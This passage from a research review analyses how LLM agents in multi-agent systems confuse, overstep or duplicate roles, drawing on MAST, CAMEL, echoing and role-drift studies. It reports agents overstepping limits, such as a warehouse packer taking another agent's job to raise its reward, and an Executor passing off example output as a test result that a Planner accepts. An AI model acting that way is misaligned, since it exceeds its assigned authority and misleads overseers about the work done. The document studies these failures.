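The taxonomy cannot settle the question either, because Cemri and colleagues deliberately focused on failures that better design could reduce. The effects of organization and ability may also depend on each other. For instance, a second check of the code is more useful if the programmer agent makes many mistakes, but it achieves little if the reviewer's model cannot recognize them.

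Organization also covers more than roles. The larger gain in ChatDev came from a version that let agents return to earlier work. So even if Cemri and colleagues are right about organization, most of the benefit could come from better workflows and checks, and little from clearer role descriptions.

### Issue reports and failed debates

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* counts problems reported on GitHub, where developers share software and users post bug reports and requests, known as issues. The researchers collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 popular projects, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2. A language model selected 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and manual review reduced these to 944. Each issue received one label for its main problem. The label "Role issue" was given to 36 of them (3.8 percent), of which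 30 were errors in assigning roles and six were wrong role labels in logs or chat histories.

Several role problems appear under other headings. Coordination and handoff problems, which can lead to duplicated or incomplete work, account for 62 issues. A case where an agent used tools meant for another agent counts as a tool issue, and a case where a wrong role assignment led other agents to misread the context counts as a communication issue. The 944 issues also include requests for new features (13.2 percent) and complaints about documentation (2.8 percent), which are not agent failures.

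Issue reports are likely to miss unclear roles. Users who wrote a vague role can rewrite it, so they have little reason to report a bug. They may also not notice the failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that 75.17 percent of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without an error message.

The selection of issues is another weakness. The researchers judged that 102 issues in a random sample of 500 concerned multi-agent systems. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 4,700 such issues, but they ended up with 944. They must have applied stricter criteria later or lost most of the relevant issues, and either could have changed the share of role problems.

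Still, the study gives some evidence that unclear roles are not a major cause of issues. Its researchers recorded causes separately from the issues themselves, and the most frequent causes were problems with workflow, tool integration and memory.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports role or access problems in 393 (12%) of 3,211 failed debates between agents. Most of the agents first answered a question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong result, and the taxonomy covers the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. A run can have several labels.

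The role figures from the three studies therefore have different denominators:

| Study | What it counts | Size | Role problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Failure labels, often several per run | 1,642 runs | 1.5% of labels |
| *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* | Issue reports, with one label each | 944 issues | 3.8% of issues |
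| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debates, often with several labels each | 3,211 debates | About 12% of debates, including access problems |

Other problems were far more common in the debates. In 94.9 percent of failed debates, the agents did not recover from an error, and in 83.4 percent, the way they reached consensus was flawed. For example, they agreed too early or abandoned a correct minority answer.

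Pitre and colleagues also compared debates that differed only in whether the agents had explicit roles, such as skeptic or verifier. The roles had no detectable effect on failures, whereas letting agents retrieve evidence reduced the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. But agents in a debate mostly work on the same question, so they depend less on a division of labor than ChatDev's agents do. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not fully cover software development or agents that interact mainly through files and tools.

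Pitre and colleagues also looked at 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2 percent of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both successful and failed debates, so counting them only in the failed debates could have made them look like a major cause of failure. Coordination failures appeared in 14 percent of successful debates and 53 percent of failed ones. They used different instructions to find errors in the two groups, so small differences between the groups mean little, but the difference in coordination failures is large.

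Some of those coordination failures may be role problems. Moderator or hierarchy failures occurred in 12.0 percent of successful debates and 42.5 percent of failed ones. A moderator that does not resolve a disagreement may be failing at its assigned role, or may never have been assigned that role. In the standard debates, the moderator intervened only to select a final answer if the agents failed to agree.

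There is no comparable evidence about MAST's role label. A smaller breakdown of ChatDev and MetaGPT runs by outcome contains no role labels among either the successful or the failed runs, so it cannot show whether role violations make failure more likely.

### One run, two ways to label it

These taxonomies mostly label what agents visibly did, whereas an unclear role is a possible reason they did it. The table below uses the HyperAgent run to show how much this distinction matters. The middle column gives the MAST label that seems to fit each event best, and the right column gives the role problem that could have caused it. Both sets of labels are illustrative.

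| Event | Label for the behavior | Possible role problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Navigator works out an unrequested fix | Disobeying the role specification | Its role left open whether it could propose fixes |
| The Navigator does not tell the Planner about the fix | Withholding information | Its role omitted what it had to report |
| The Executor presents example output in place of a test result | Checking incorrectly | None, since running tests was its central duty |
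| The Planner accepts the output | Checking incompletely or not at all | No agent had the job of confirming that a test had run |

Labeling the four events by behavior gives one role problem, and labeling them by possible cause gives three. The prompts would help decide between these counts. If the prompts required the Navigator to report everything it found, it violated a clear role by withholding the fix, but if they left this out, its role was unclear.

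The same uncertainty affects the whole dataset. Unclear roles could lead agents to repeat one another's steps, leave questions unasked, drift away from the task, withhold or ignore information, stop too early or too late, or skip a check. Together with the role label, these failure modes make up about 61 percent of the labels in MAST. Role problems almost certainly account for a much smaller share, because all of these failures have other common causes. The share could even be below the role label's 1.5 percent, since some agents given that label disobeyed clear instructions. The counts alone are not enough to narrow this range.

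*MAD*, the published dataset of these traces and their labels, includes a ChatDev run with at least nine of the 14 labels. The agents repeated steps, withheld information and ignored one another's input. The run does not have the role label, but unclear roles could have contributed to several of these failures.

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifying agents made only superficial checks although their prompts required thorough verification. The instruction was arguably too vague for this to count as disobedience, because "thorough" doesn't tell the verifier of a chess program whether it has to test every rule.

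Labeling causes directly is also difficult. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has a single identifiable cause, because agents depend on one another's work in complicated ways. It uses annotations from several experts for each run. In *MAESTRO*, three language models acting as judges gave different detailed explanations for failures despite having the same information and definitions. They saw only the final response and the correct answer, so they might agree more often if they could read the full trace.

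Repetition, the most common label in MAST, often has nothing to do with roles. The label can apply when two agents have overlapping duties, but also when a single agent redoes steps it has already completed. With Qwen, ChatDev repeated steps in 96 of 100 runs and failed to recognize when to stop in 94. An agent that doesn't recognize it has finished is likely to keep working even if its role is clear.

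The GitHub issues include similar loops. In one, parallel tasks kept repeating and the component that should have combined their results never ran. The researchers attribute such loops to missing stop conditions, weak control and poor coordination. Lost memory can also cause them.

The model also affects how often agents repeat themselves. MetaGPT repeated steps in 35 of 100 runs with Qwen and in 99 of 100 with CodeLlama. Its roles presumably stayed the same, so overlapping duties alone cannot explain the difference, although a weaker model may need clearer boundaries between roles. Better role descriptions might keep two agents from searching the same files, but they would do little to help an agent that cannot tell when its work is done.

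## Agents that take over another agent's job

Departures from assigned roles make up only 1.5 percent of the failure labels in MAST, but researchers who look specifically for them find them often. In one set of tests, ChatDev's CEO or CPO overstepped its role in nearly half of all cases. Vague role descriptions probably explain some of this. But agents also overstep roles that their prompts describe clearly, and further training can largely prevent this without changing the descriptions.

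### Role flipping

In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the problem, which they called role flipping. They paired two copies of GPT-3.5, a "user" that gives instructions and an "assistant" that carries them out. For example, a stock trader might direct a Python programmer in building a trading bot. In some conversations, the assistant suddenly started giving the instructions, and the user followed them.

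"CAMEL: Communicative Agents for 'Mind' Exploration of Large Language Model Society" lists role flipping, in which the assistant agent starts instructing the user agent, among the main problems in its generated conversations. Roles flipped even though the assistant's prompt included "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!" The software ended any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction, but the paper does not report how often roles flipped. The prompt left little doubt about which agent was supposed to give instructions, so an unclear role is not a good explanation for these flips.

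Li and colleagues also advise against letting the assistant ask questions, because questions can lead to a role flip. However, an assistant that never asks questions cannot clear up a vague instruction.

### Agents that copy their partner

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied a similar failure in agents that bargain with each other. In one scenario, a customer agent books a room from a hotel agent. Each has its own goal, tools and private information, and they interact only through messages. In one conversation, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. The researchers call it echoing when an agent abandons its assigned identity and adopts its partner's language or aims.

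In one study, GPT-4o checked more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars, industrial supplies and medical problems for echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role. In the three kinds of sales conversation, the rates depended heavily on the model that played the customer. They were 2 to 10 percent for GPT-5 and 5 to 13 percent for GPT-4.1, but 64 to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rates also varied with the setting, and GPT-4o's was 58 percent in car sales but 17 percent in supply purchases. Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than models that did not (32.8 against 37.7 percent), and more reasoning did not lower the rate further. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

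The judge agreed with human reviewers on 91.1 percent of 150 sampled conversations. Its errors could therefore explain small differences between models, but not rates above 60 percent.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested whether a clearer role would reduce echoing. Their shortest prompt said only that the agent was a customer booking a hotel room. A longer one added that it should look for the best value within its limits. The longest also said that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. The longer prompts reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most susceptible model, stayed between 64 and 73 percent with all three. Because only the role text changed, the comparison tests fairly directly whether ambiguity causes echoing, and ambiguity was evidently not the main cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

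Changing the format of the replies seems to have helped more. When each reply had to briefly state the agent's role before the message itself, echoing fell to about 9 percent. This test left out the Gemini models, some of which had very high rates, so comparing this figure with the overall average would exaggerate the improvement. Stating the role gives the agent no new information about its job, so if it works, the agents had probably lost track of a role they already had enough information to play.

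Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may emphasize business roles. Companies also train these models mainly to serve people, so an agent playing a customer may slip back into serving. Such a slip is closer to person-role conflict than to role ambiguity, with the model's training in place of an employee's values. Training to serve does not explain the flips in *CAMEL*, where the agent that was supposed to serve began to give orders.

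Echoing was much rarer in the medical consultations, where only a few of the models did it. This may be because a doctor has clear authority over a patient's treatment, or because doctor and patient want roughly the same thing and have no price to negotiate. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

About 93 percent of all conversations ended successfully, for example with a booking. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that completion rates hide echoing, and they are right that a booking counts as a success even if the customer agent accepted poor terms. But they looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so their data cannot be used to tell whether echoing also makes conversations fail.

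### Losing the thread over a long conversation

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models similarly departed noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the conversation grows while the system prompt stays the same length, so the original instructions influence each reply less and less. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a much later median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but that figure comes from a simulation, so it is not evidence of when real agents drift.

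The way software presents the conversation to each agent can also cause confusion. *SPASM* (2026) reports frequent echoing when the software built an agent's history by joining all the messages together, and none when it built the history differently. An agent that reads a joined transcript may have trouble telling which lines are its own, and a better role description would not do much about that.

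Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, measured role drift in teams of 10 to 12 agents, with roles such as planner, retriever, verifier and executor. In a typical violation, a verifier starts planning, or an executor makes a change that no other agent approved. When the agents had only role prompts to keep them in role, an automated judge rated 64 to 73 percent of turns as consistent with the agent's role. The rates were lowest in the 12-agent teams, which mixed models from at least five families.

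Maliha and colleagues also gave the tasks to a single agent, which had no other agents' work to take over. The judge found its turns consistent with its role 62 to 68 percent of the time, only about 2 to 6 points less often than in the teams. Much of what the judge counted as drift must therefore be something other than overstepping, so these numbers do not mean that agents in teams spent a third of their turns doing one another's jobs.

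Maliha and colleagues argue that agents drift toward other roles, not just away from their own. They represented each message as a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the message does. They measured how far each message lay outside the agent's own role and how far it extended into the other agents' roles. The correlation between the two measures was 0.76. However, the other roles in a ten-agent team together cover most of what a team member might do, so almost any departure from one role is likely to overlap with another.

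Confusion about roles can nevertheless hurt performance. On a set of business tasks, the 12-agent team with role prompts alone succeeded 59.2 percent of the time. Success fell to 42.5 percent when the researchers asked an agent to do another agent's job, and to 39.8 percent when they routed a correct intermediate result through an agent that had no authority to act on it. These disruptions were artificial, so the results do not measure how much ordinary drift lowers the success rate.

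*Drift No More* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when an agent drifts from its role, it also tends to drift from the task and the current state of the work. The researchers studied 200 conversations among ten agents that all used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and had a stronger model label 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted. They then compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during each turn with its activity when it read the task, the agent's role and the current state of the work. Similarity to the role correlated with similarity to the task (0.78) and to the current state (0.72).

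An agent that drifts from its role also tends to lose track of the task and of recent developments. A general failure to keep track of context explains this better than an unclear role alone, since an agent can misunderstand its own duties and still know what the team is trying to build. But these correlations may arise partly because a planner's role and the task it plans involve many of the same ideas.

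### A score for role clarity

In the main study of overstepping in ChatDev, Zhou and colleagues found that it occurs mostly while the CEO and the CPO discuss what the software should do. These are the two agents whose prompts do not settle which of them decides. Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure how well each agent keeps to its role with a number they could also use in training.

The calculation begins by turning text into vectors. One vector, r_j, represents the description of role j, and another, b_i, represents everything that agent i did during the run. Their cosine similarity is

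s_ij = cos(b_i, r_j)

It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A function called softmax then converts each agent's similarities into shares that add up to 1:

p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the shares respond to differences in similarity. Raising it makes the shares more even.

If each agent's behavior matched its own role and no other, the shares would form the identity matrix, with 1 for each agent's own role and 0 everywhere else. Zhou and colleagues subtract the identity matrix from the actual shares to get a matrix M. They square all the entries of M, add them up and take the square root, which gives a measure of distance called the Frobenius norm, ‖M‖. The role clarity score is

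C = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

This invented example has two agents and a temperature of 0.1. The first number in each cell is the similarity, and the second is the share after the softmax.

| Behavior of | CEO description | CPO description |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.60 → 0.12 |
| CPO | 0.65 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.73 |

Subtracting the identity matrix leaves −0.12 and 0.12 in the CEO's row, and 0.27 and −0.27 in the CPO's row. The norm is √(0.12² + 0.12² + 0.27² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.42, so the score is 1 / 1.42 ≈ 0.7.

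With two roles, the score has a simple interpretation. If both agents have the same share p for their own role, each of the four entries of M has the size 1 − p. The norm is then 2(1 − p), so

C = 1 / (3 − 2p)

The score is 1 when p is 1. It is 0.5 when p is 0.5, which means the two roles are indistinguishable by this measure. It falls to one third if each agent's behavior matches only the other's description.

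The untrained agents scored 0.53 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.50 with Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models. These scores correspond to shares of about 0.56 and 0.50 for an agent's own role, so the measure could barely distinguish the CEO from the CPO, if at all. With three roles, a score of 0.41 instead of 0.5 would mean that the measure provided no information.

Similar role descriptions or a high temperature can keep the score near 0.5 even when the agents behave differently. In the invented example, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 lowers the score from about 0.7 to 0.52, even though the agents' behavior doesn't change.

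### Training the CEO and the CPO

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the two agents, which means that they trained the existing models further on selected examples. They collected conversations between a CEO and a CPO and kept only those in which both agents followed their roles and the required format. One version of the training taught the models to reproduce such conversations. Another version also included a clarity term, which penalized a model when the share p for its own role was low:

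loss = text loss + λ × (average of −log p_ii)

The text loss measures how badly the model predicts the example conversations, and λ sets the weight of the clarity term.

The agents were tested on 500 programming tasks. A task counted as overstepping if an agent went outside its role at least once in ten turns.

| Version | Overstepping, Qwen | Clarity score, Qwen | Overstepping, Llama | Clarity score, Llama |
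|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 46.4% | 0.53 | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned with the clarity term | 8.4% | 0.91 | 0.2% | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned without the clarity term | 10.6% | 0.52 | 0.0% | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced overstepping, but nearly all of the improvement came from training on examples of good behavior, not from the clarity term. With Qwen, the difference between 10.6 and 8.4 percent is 11 tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. With Llama, the version without the term did better by one task.

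The results also cast doubt on the score as a measure of how well agents keep to their roles. When the researchers left out the clarity term, overstepping almost disappeared, but the score hardly changed when it should have risen.

The reason may be how Zhou and colleagues compute the score. They use the model under training to turn the agents' behavior into vectors, while the vectors for the role descriptions stay fixed. Training can therefore raise the score by changing how the model represents a message internally, even if the message stays the same. This may explain most of the rise from 0.53 to 0.91.

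### What the overstepping rate measures

The overstepping rate also has a weakness, because it depends on a marker that an agent writes to announce a decision and end the discussion. Zhou and colleagues calculated the rate in two ways, one counting only correctly formatted markers and the other also accepting the same word without its brackets. For the original Qwen model, the rates were 46.4 and 67.0 percent, so the brackets alone changed the result by about 20 points. After they fine-tuned both agents, the rates were 8.4 and 9.0 percent, so the models had clearly learned at least to format the marker correctly.

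The researchers had also used the marker to choose the training conversations, so the training rewarded a habit closely tied to the test. An agent that ends a discussion too early may well overstep its role, as ChatDev's CPO arguably did in the traces behind MAST. But a CPO could also argue the CEO out of a decision without using the marker, and it is unclear whether the rate would capture this.

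Better role-keeping did not make the software much better. On a separate set of software requests, overstepping fell from 81.3 to 15.5 percent with Qwen and from 62.3 to 0 percent with Llama. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by only 1.4 and 5.9 points. It is the average of three measures:

- how much of the code is free of unfinished placeholders;
- how many of the programs run;
- how close the program is in meaning to the request.

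None of them tests whether the program works as the customer wanted. With Qwen, the share of runnable programs even fell slightly, from 97.1 to 95.6 percent.

If less overstepping caused the whole gain, each case avoided raised quality by about 2 points with Qwen and 9 points with Llama. The true effects are probably smaller, because training on good conversations may have improved the agents in other ways. Most of the overstepping between these two agents apparently did little harm. They run on the same model and discuss the same question, so it may not matter much which of them decides.

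### Unclear descriptions or disobedient models

Zhou and colleagues present their work as a way to improve role clarity, but they changed the models and left the role descriptions the same. Whether agents overstep their roles in ChatDev therefore depends on more than those descriptions.

Qwen and Llama had the same job descriptions, but they differed in which agent's fine-tuning reduced overstepping more. Qwen's overstepping rate fell to 18.0 percent when the researchers fine-tuned only the CPO, but only to 40.6 percent when they fine-tuned only the CEO. Llama's rate was 15.6 percent after fine-tuning only the CPO and less than 1 percent after fine-tuning only the CEO.

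Ambiguity could still have contributed, because examples can supply what a description leaves out. If the CEO made the final decision in most of the training conversations, the agents may have learned that as a rule. A more direct test would add one sentence to both prompts saying who decides, without changing the models. Cemri and colleagues came close to this when they gave the superior agent the final say, but they also changed the instructions for checking.

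### Why the rates differ so much

Zhou and colleagues' 46 percent is the share of runs with at least one violation, whereas MAST's 1.5 percent is a share of all failure labels, so the two figures are not directly comparable. When violations are counted by run, the two studies agree well for weak models, since ChatDev received MAST's role label in 45 of its 100 runs with CodeLlama.

The stronger models in MAST lower its overall share of overstepping. Zhou and colleagues also focused on the part of ChatDev where overstepping is most common.

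Rates per turn also differ from rates per run. Suppose agents leave their roles in 30 percent of turns, roughly as in the teams that Maliha and colleagues studied, and that turns are independent. The chance of at least one violation in ten turns is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. The same behavior could therefore be reported as 30 percent of turns, 97 percent of ten-turn runs or a few percent of all failure labels.

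### A packer that started picking

Sometimes an agent has a good reason to take over another agent's job. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse where a picker brought items from the shelves to a transfer zone and a packer shipped them. Each agent earned 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 points for each second it was idle. The packer worked faster than the picker, so it often had nothing to do. The agents could not communicate, and each one's goal was to maximize its own score. They had role names but no instruction to stick to one job, and the software let either agent do both.

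With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the packer took over picking in 9 of 10 runs, from the start in four and from the second task in five. The packer never did this with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model. In one run where the packer kept to its role, its score fell to −18.8, the penalty for about three minutes of waiting.

Huang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more flexible in pursuing rewards. The gap between 9 and 0 is too large to plausibly be chance, but any two models differ in many ways, so this comparison cannot establish that capability is the reason. They also attribute the switch to the penalty for idleness, but they report no runs without it, and the prospect of earning 10 points sooner might have been enough to cause the switch.

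The packers that stayed in their role did not necessarily do so out of respect for it. In the only Gemini run where the packer stayed in its role, it explained that fetching items itself offered no guaranteed reward and could lower its score. A GPT-4o mini packer noted that its score was falling and decided to be ready when the next item arrived. Neither packer mentioned that picking was the other agent's job. With different rewards, the same agents might well have switched.

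Some evidence suggests that the switch was a violation. One Gemini packer fetched the item, writing that this "deviates from standard procedure" but was an essential optimization. The role names had apparently been enough to suggest a boundary.

However, nobody had told the packer not to pick. Its instructions were to maximize its score, and it lost points by waiting. Many warehouse managers would want an idle packer to help out. The packer's authority was ambiguous, and the scoring system gave it a reason to interpret its role broadly.

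Huang and colleagues define the risk as a change of roles that reduces the group's performance, but they counted every switch and did not measure whether the two agents together shipped more or fewer items.

The published examples suggest that taking over another agent's job could help or hurt. In one, the packer decided to get an item that the picker was already on a long trip to fetch. In another, the packer set out to intercept the picker and take a keyboard before the picker could deliver it. The order might ship sooner because the packer is faster, but the picker's trip would be wasted, and the packer had no way to suggest that the picker fetch something else. The packer would have been more useful if it had fetched the next item instead.

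Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that in a medical consultation, ordinary sharing of knowledge can look like one agent stepping into the other's role. Maliha and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing roles may also suppress useful behavior that several roles legitimately share. Any count of overstepping is therefore likely to include some sensible help.

Taking over another agent's job is more clearly harmful when the division of roles is a safeguard. A programmer agent that approves its own code removes a check on the work, even if the code is correct, whereas a packing agent that also picks items does not. A designer who needs to keep roles separate can enforce this through permissions instead of relying on job titles.

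In the warehouse, the packer's instructions neither forbade it to pick nor invited it to help when idle, though one more sentence could have done either. Gemini's packer would have been disobedient if it had kept picking after an explicit ban, but if it had stopped, the missing instruction would explain much of why it had picked before.

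## Duplicated work when tasks are divided unclearly

The warehouse packer that set off for an item the picker was already fetching had an incentive to do so, since it lost points by waiting. Agents also duplicate work without such an incentive when an orchestrator divides a task badly, as happened in an experiment by Huang and colleagues and in Anthropic's research system. Vague roles may not have been the main cause in either case, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices and often cannot see what the others are doing.

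### Three workers and a coffee shop

Huang and colleagues simulated a team that wrote a market research report for a new coffee shop in a university district. A task allocator divided the user's request among three workers, who sent their texts directly to the user. Each agent sent only one message, so the workers could not ask the allocator questions. The allocator was instructed not to assign overlapping work and was allowed to leave a worker idle.

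The researchers wrote three versions of the request:

- The least ambiguous version asked for three sections, on the target audience, on competitors, and on marketing and pricing.
- The moderately ambiguous version asked for a detailed competitor analysis and some innovative pricing strategies based on it.
- The most ambiguous version asked for a comprehensive market overview and business strategy.

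The allocator saw the request in all 18 runs, and the workers also saw it in half of them. Each combination had three runs.

GPT-5, acting as judge, read the allocator's plan and the workers' texts and scored their redundancy from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 meant the tasks were distinct and the texts did not overlap. Scores of 4 to 7 meant significant overlap, as when one worker summarizes a topic and another writes a full article on it. Scores of 8 to 10 meant the texts were nearly copies of each other.

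| Request | Only the allocator saw it | The workers saw it too |
|---|---|---|
| Least ambiguous | 3, 1, 4 (average 2.7) | 3, 2, 3 (average 2.7) |
| Moderately ambiguous | 3, 6, 4 (average 4.3) | 7, 6, 8 (average 7.0) |
| Most ambiguous | 4, 2, 2 (average 2.7) | 2, 5, 3 (average 3.3) |

Huang and colleagues report that none of the 18 runs was completely free of redundancy. They conclude that some overlap is inherent in writing tasks because topics are hard to separate sharply. Their scores suggest a milder conclusion, since ten of the runs scored 3 or less, the range their rules assign to texts with no overlapping work, and one of those ten got the lowest possible score.

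They also report that overlap was consistently higher when the workers saw the request. It averaged 4.3 with access and 3.2 without, but most of the difference comes from the moderately ambiguous request, and there was no difference for the least ambiguous one. Even for the moderately ambiguous request, the evidence is weak because there were only three runs with access and three without. If access made no difference, a result this strong in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

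The effect is still plausible, because a worker that sees the whole request may answer more than its own part. When the request names three sections, seeing it only confirms the division of labor, which may be why access did no harm in that case. The study of agile teams suggested that team members benefit from knowing one another's roles. Knowing what the customer wants is different, and it may make roles less distinct if the allocator has not defined them clearly.

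### Is moderate ambiguity the worst kind?

Huang and colleagues claim that agents duplicate more work when instructions are moderately ambiguous than when they are fully clear or fully ambiguous. They suggest that agents with partly defined roles try to adapt but make conflicting guesses about who does what. To support this, they cite the 1970 article that introduced the standard questionnaire on role ambiguity, and later work on how organizations neglect coordination.

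The human findings suggest that more ambiguity goes with somewhat worse performance. They are not evidence that performance peaks at moderate ambiguity, but they don't rule it out, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits and can miss a rise followed by a fall.

The moderately ambiguous request had the highest average score across both setups, at 5.7, compared with 2.7 for the least ambiguous request and 3.0 for the most ambiguous one. If the three requests were equally prone to overlap, one of them would stand out this much only about one time in 200. So 18 runs are enough to show that this particular request caused more duplication than the other two.

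They are not enough to show that moderate ambiguity was the reason, because each level of ambiguity was tested with only one request. Repeating the same three requests a hundred more times would not solve this problem. The moderately ambiguous request also differs from the others in at least two ways that have little to do with ambiguity.

The task had two parts, but there were three workers. Huang and colleagues say that two would have been enough. The allocator could have left the third worker idle, but it created an overlapping task for it. The problem was overstaffing, and the allocator's instructions were fairly clear on this point. It either did not follow them or failed to detect that the new task overlapped with the others.

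The other difference is that the pricing strategies had to build on the competitor analysis. Because the workers wrote at the same time, the pricing worker could not read the analysis and probably had to redo some of it. They might have overlapped here even if their roles had been perfectly clear. Finishing the analysis before starting on pricing would have helped more than describing either job better.

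The second request may also not be more ambiguous than the first in a way that matters for roles. Huang and colleagues distinguish the second and third requests mainly by how abstract their nouns are. The workers' standing prompts never changed, and an allocator can turn a vague request into clear assignments. This may have happened with the most ambiguous request, since an open-ended topic is easy to divide into three parts.

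A fairer test would use many requests at each level of ambiguity, all with the same number of independent parts, and would vary the number of workers separately. If overlap on the coffee shop's pricing report fell sharply with two workers, the surplus worker probably caused the overlap. The claim about moderate ambiguity is unproven. The experiment offers little support for the human prediction either, since the clearest and vaguest requests led to almost the same overlap.

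### Short instructions in Anthropic's research system

The best-known practical example comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025. A lead agent plans the research and sends out subagents to search the web in parallel. At first, the lead agent could give subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage." According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of the post, such instructions led subagents to duplicate work. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* describes a case in which one subagent researched the 2021 chip shortage while two others ran almost the same searches on 2025 supply chains.

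This is a clearer case of role ambiguity than the coffee shop. The subagents' only source for their roles was the lead agent's instruction, which didn't say which years, industries or questions each of them should cover. The instruction wasn't contradictory, and no subagent disobeyed it.

Anthropic then had the lead agent include four things in each delegation:

- an objective;
- a format for the output;
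- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for the task.

The boundaries address duplication most directly. Without them, a subagent with a good objective and output format could still run the same searches as another subagent. Anthropic also gave the lead agent rules for how many subagents to use, such as one for simple fact-finding, because early versions sometimes created 50 for a simple question. A similar rule could have helped the coffee shop's allocator.

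The post does not report how many searches the subagents repeated before and after these changes. Its headline result is that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research tests. This compares a team with a single agent, so it does not show whether clearer delegation helped. Much of the team's advantage may have come from doing more work, since the amount of text the models processed explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The evidence that better instructions reduced duplication is therefore the engineers' own observation. They were in a good position to notice a reduction, but they changed several things at once.

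Newer research systems delegate in a similar way. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that gives each subagent a limited objective, the relevant evidence so far and the constraints that remain unresolved. The researchers trained the lead agent and subagents together, and a judge rated whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful. Compared with training that gave every agent the same credit for the team's result, this method raised accuracy on a set of difficult web searches by 2.49 percentage points and cut the number of steps on the longest path through the work by 24.5 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that a lead agent that receives more reliable reports needs fewer extra searches to make up for bad ones. If so, some repetition comes from unreliable reports, and clearer task boundaries would not remove it.

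### Repetition despite clear assignments

Measurements from software engineering suggest that agents also duplicate work because information about earlier work is lost or missing. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) examined how often agents reread parts of files in HyperAgent and BOAD, another multi-agent coding system. It separated rereading within a single assignment from rereading of material first read in a different assignment, a distinction that MAST's label for repeated steps does not make.

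Both systems often reread material within a single assignment. A dispute over who does what cannot cause this, because only one agent is involved. HyperAgent also reread material across separate assignments, even when they went to the same role. For example, its Navigator may search a file, finish its assignment, and later start another with no record of having read that file. A shared record of what the Navigator had already found might help, but a more precise description of its job would not.

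Even a shared record does not always prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that worked in parallel on libexpat, a software library, and could read each other's notes and completed attempts. One agent submitted a change that set a new best score of 8.74. Two minutes later, the other submitted its own version of the same change and got the same score. It had read the shared log at the start of its session, before the first agent had submitted anything, and had not checked it again.

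Both agents noticed the duplication afterward. The second agent then posted a note claiming its next direction so that its teammate would avoid it. They overlapped again because the claim could only work if the teammate happened to reread the right note. The second agent's role was now clear to itself but not to its teammate, which closely resembles the gap between local and team-wide role clarity in the study of agile teams.

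The researchers responded by having a separate agent, the Advisor, assign work explicitly. Another option is to have agents claim tasks and have the software enforce the claims. Course slides from UT Austin describe an Anthropic experiment in which agents building a compiler claimed tasks by writing their names into files in a shared code repository. The slides recommend making claims "atomic", so that when two agents try to claim the same task at once, only one succeeds. Agents then don't have to remember to check each other's notes.

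### Copies of one model choose alike

Agents can also duplicate work because they are copies of one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time and had to build a game together. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work within the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop."

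Agents also converged on the same ideas in other experiments. In a writing workshop where agents could write short fiction about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission." When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but they still picked similar projects and ran into similar failures.

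Two copies of a model differ only in what they have read during the task and in the software around them. If these are the same, the copies will often make the same choices, whereas two people with the same instructions would still differ in their memories, training and tastes. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model.

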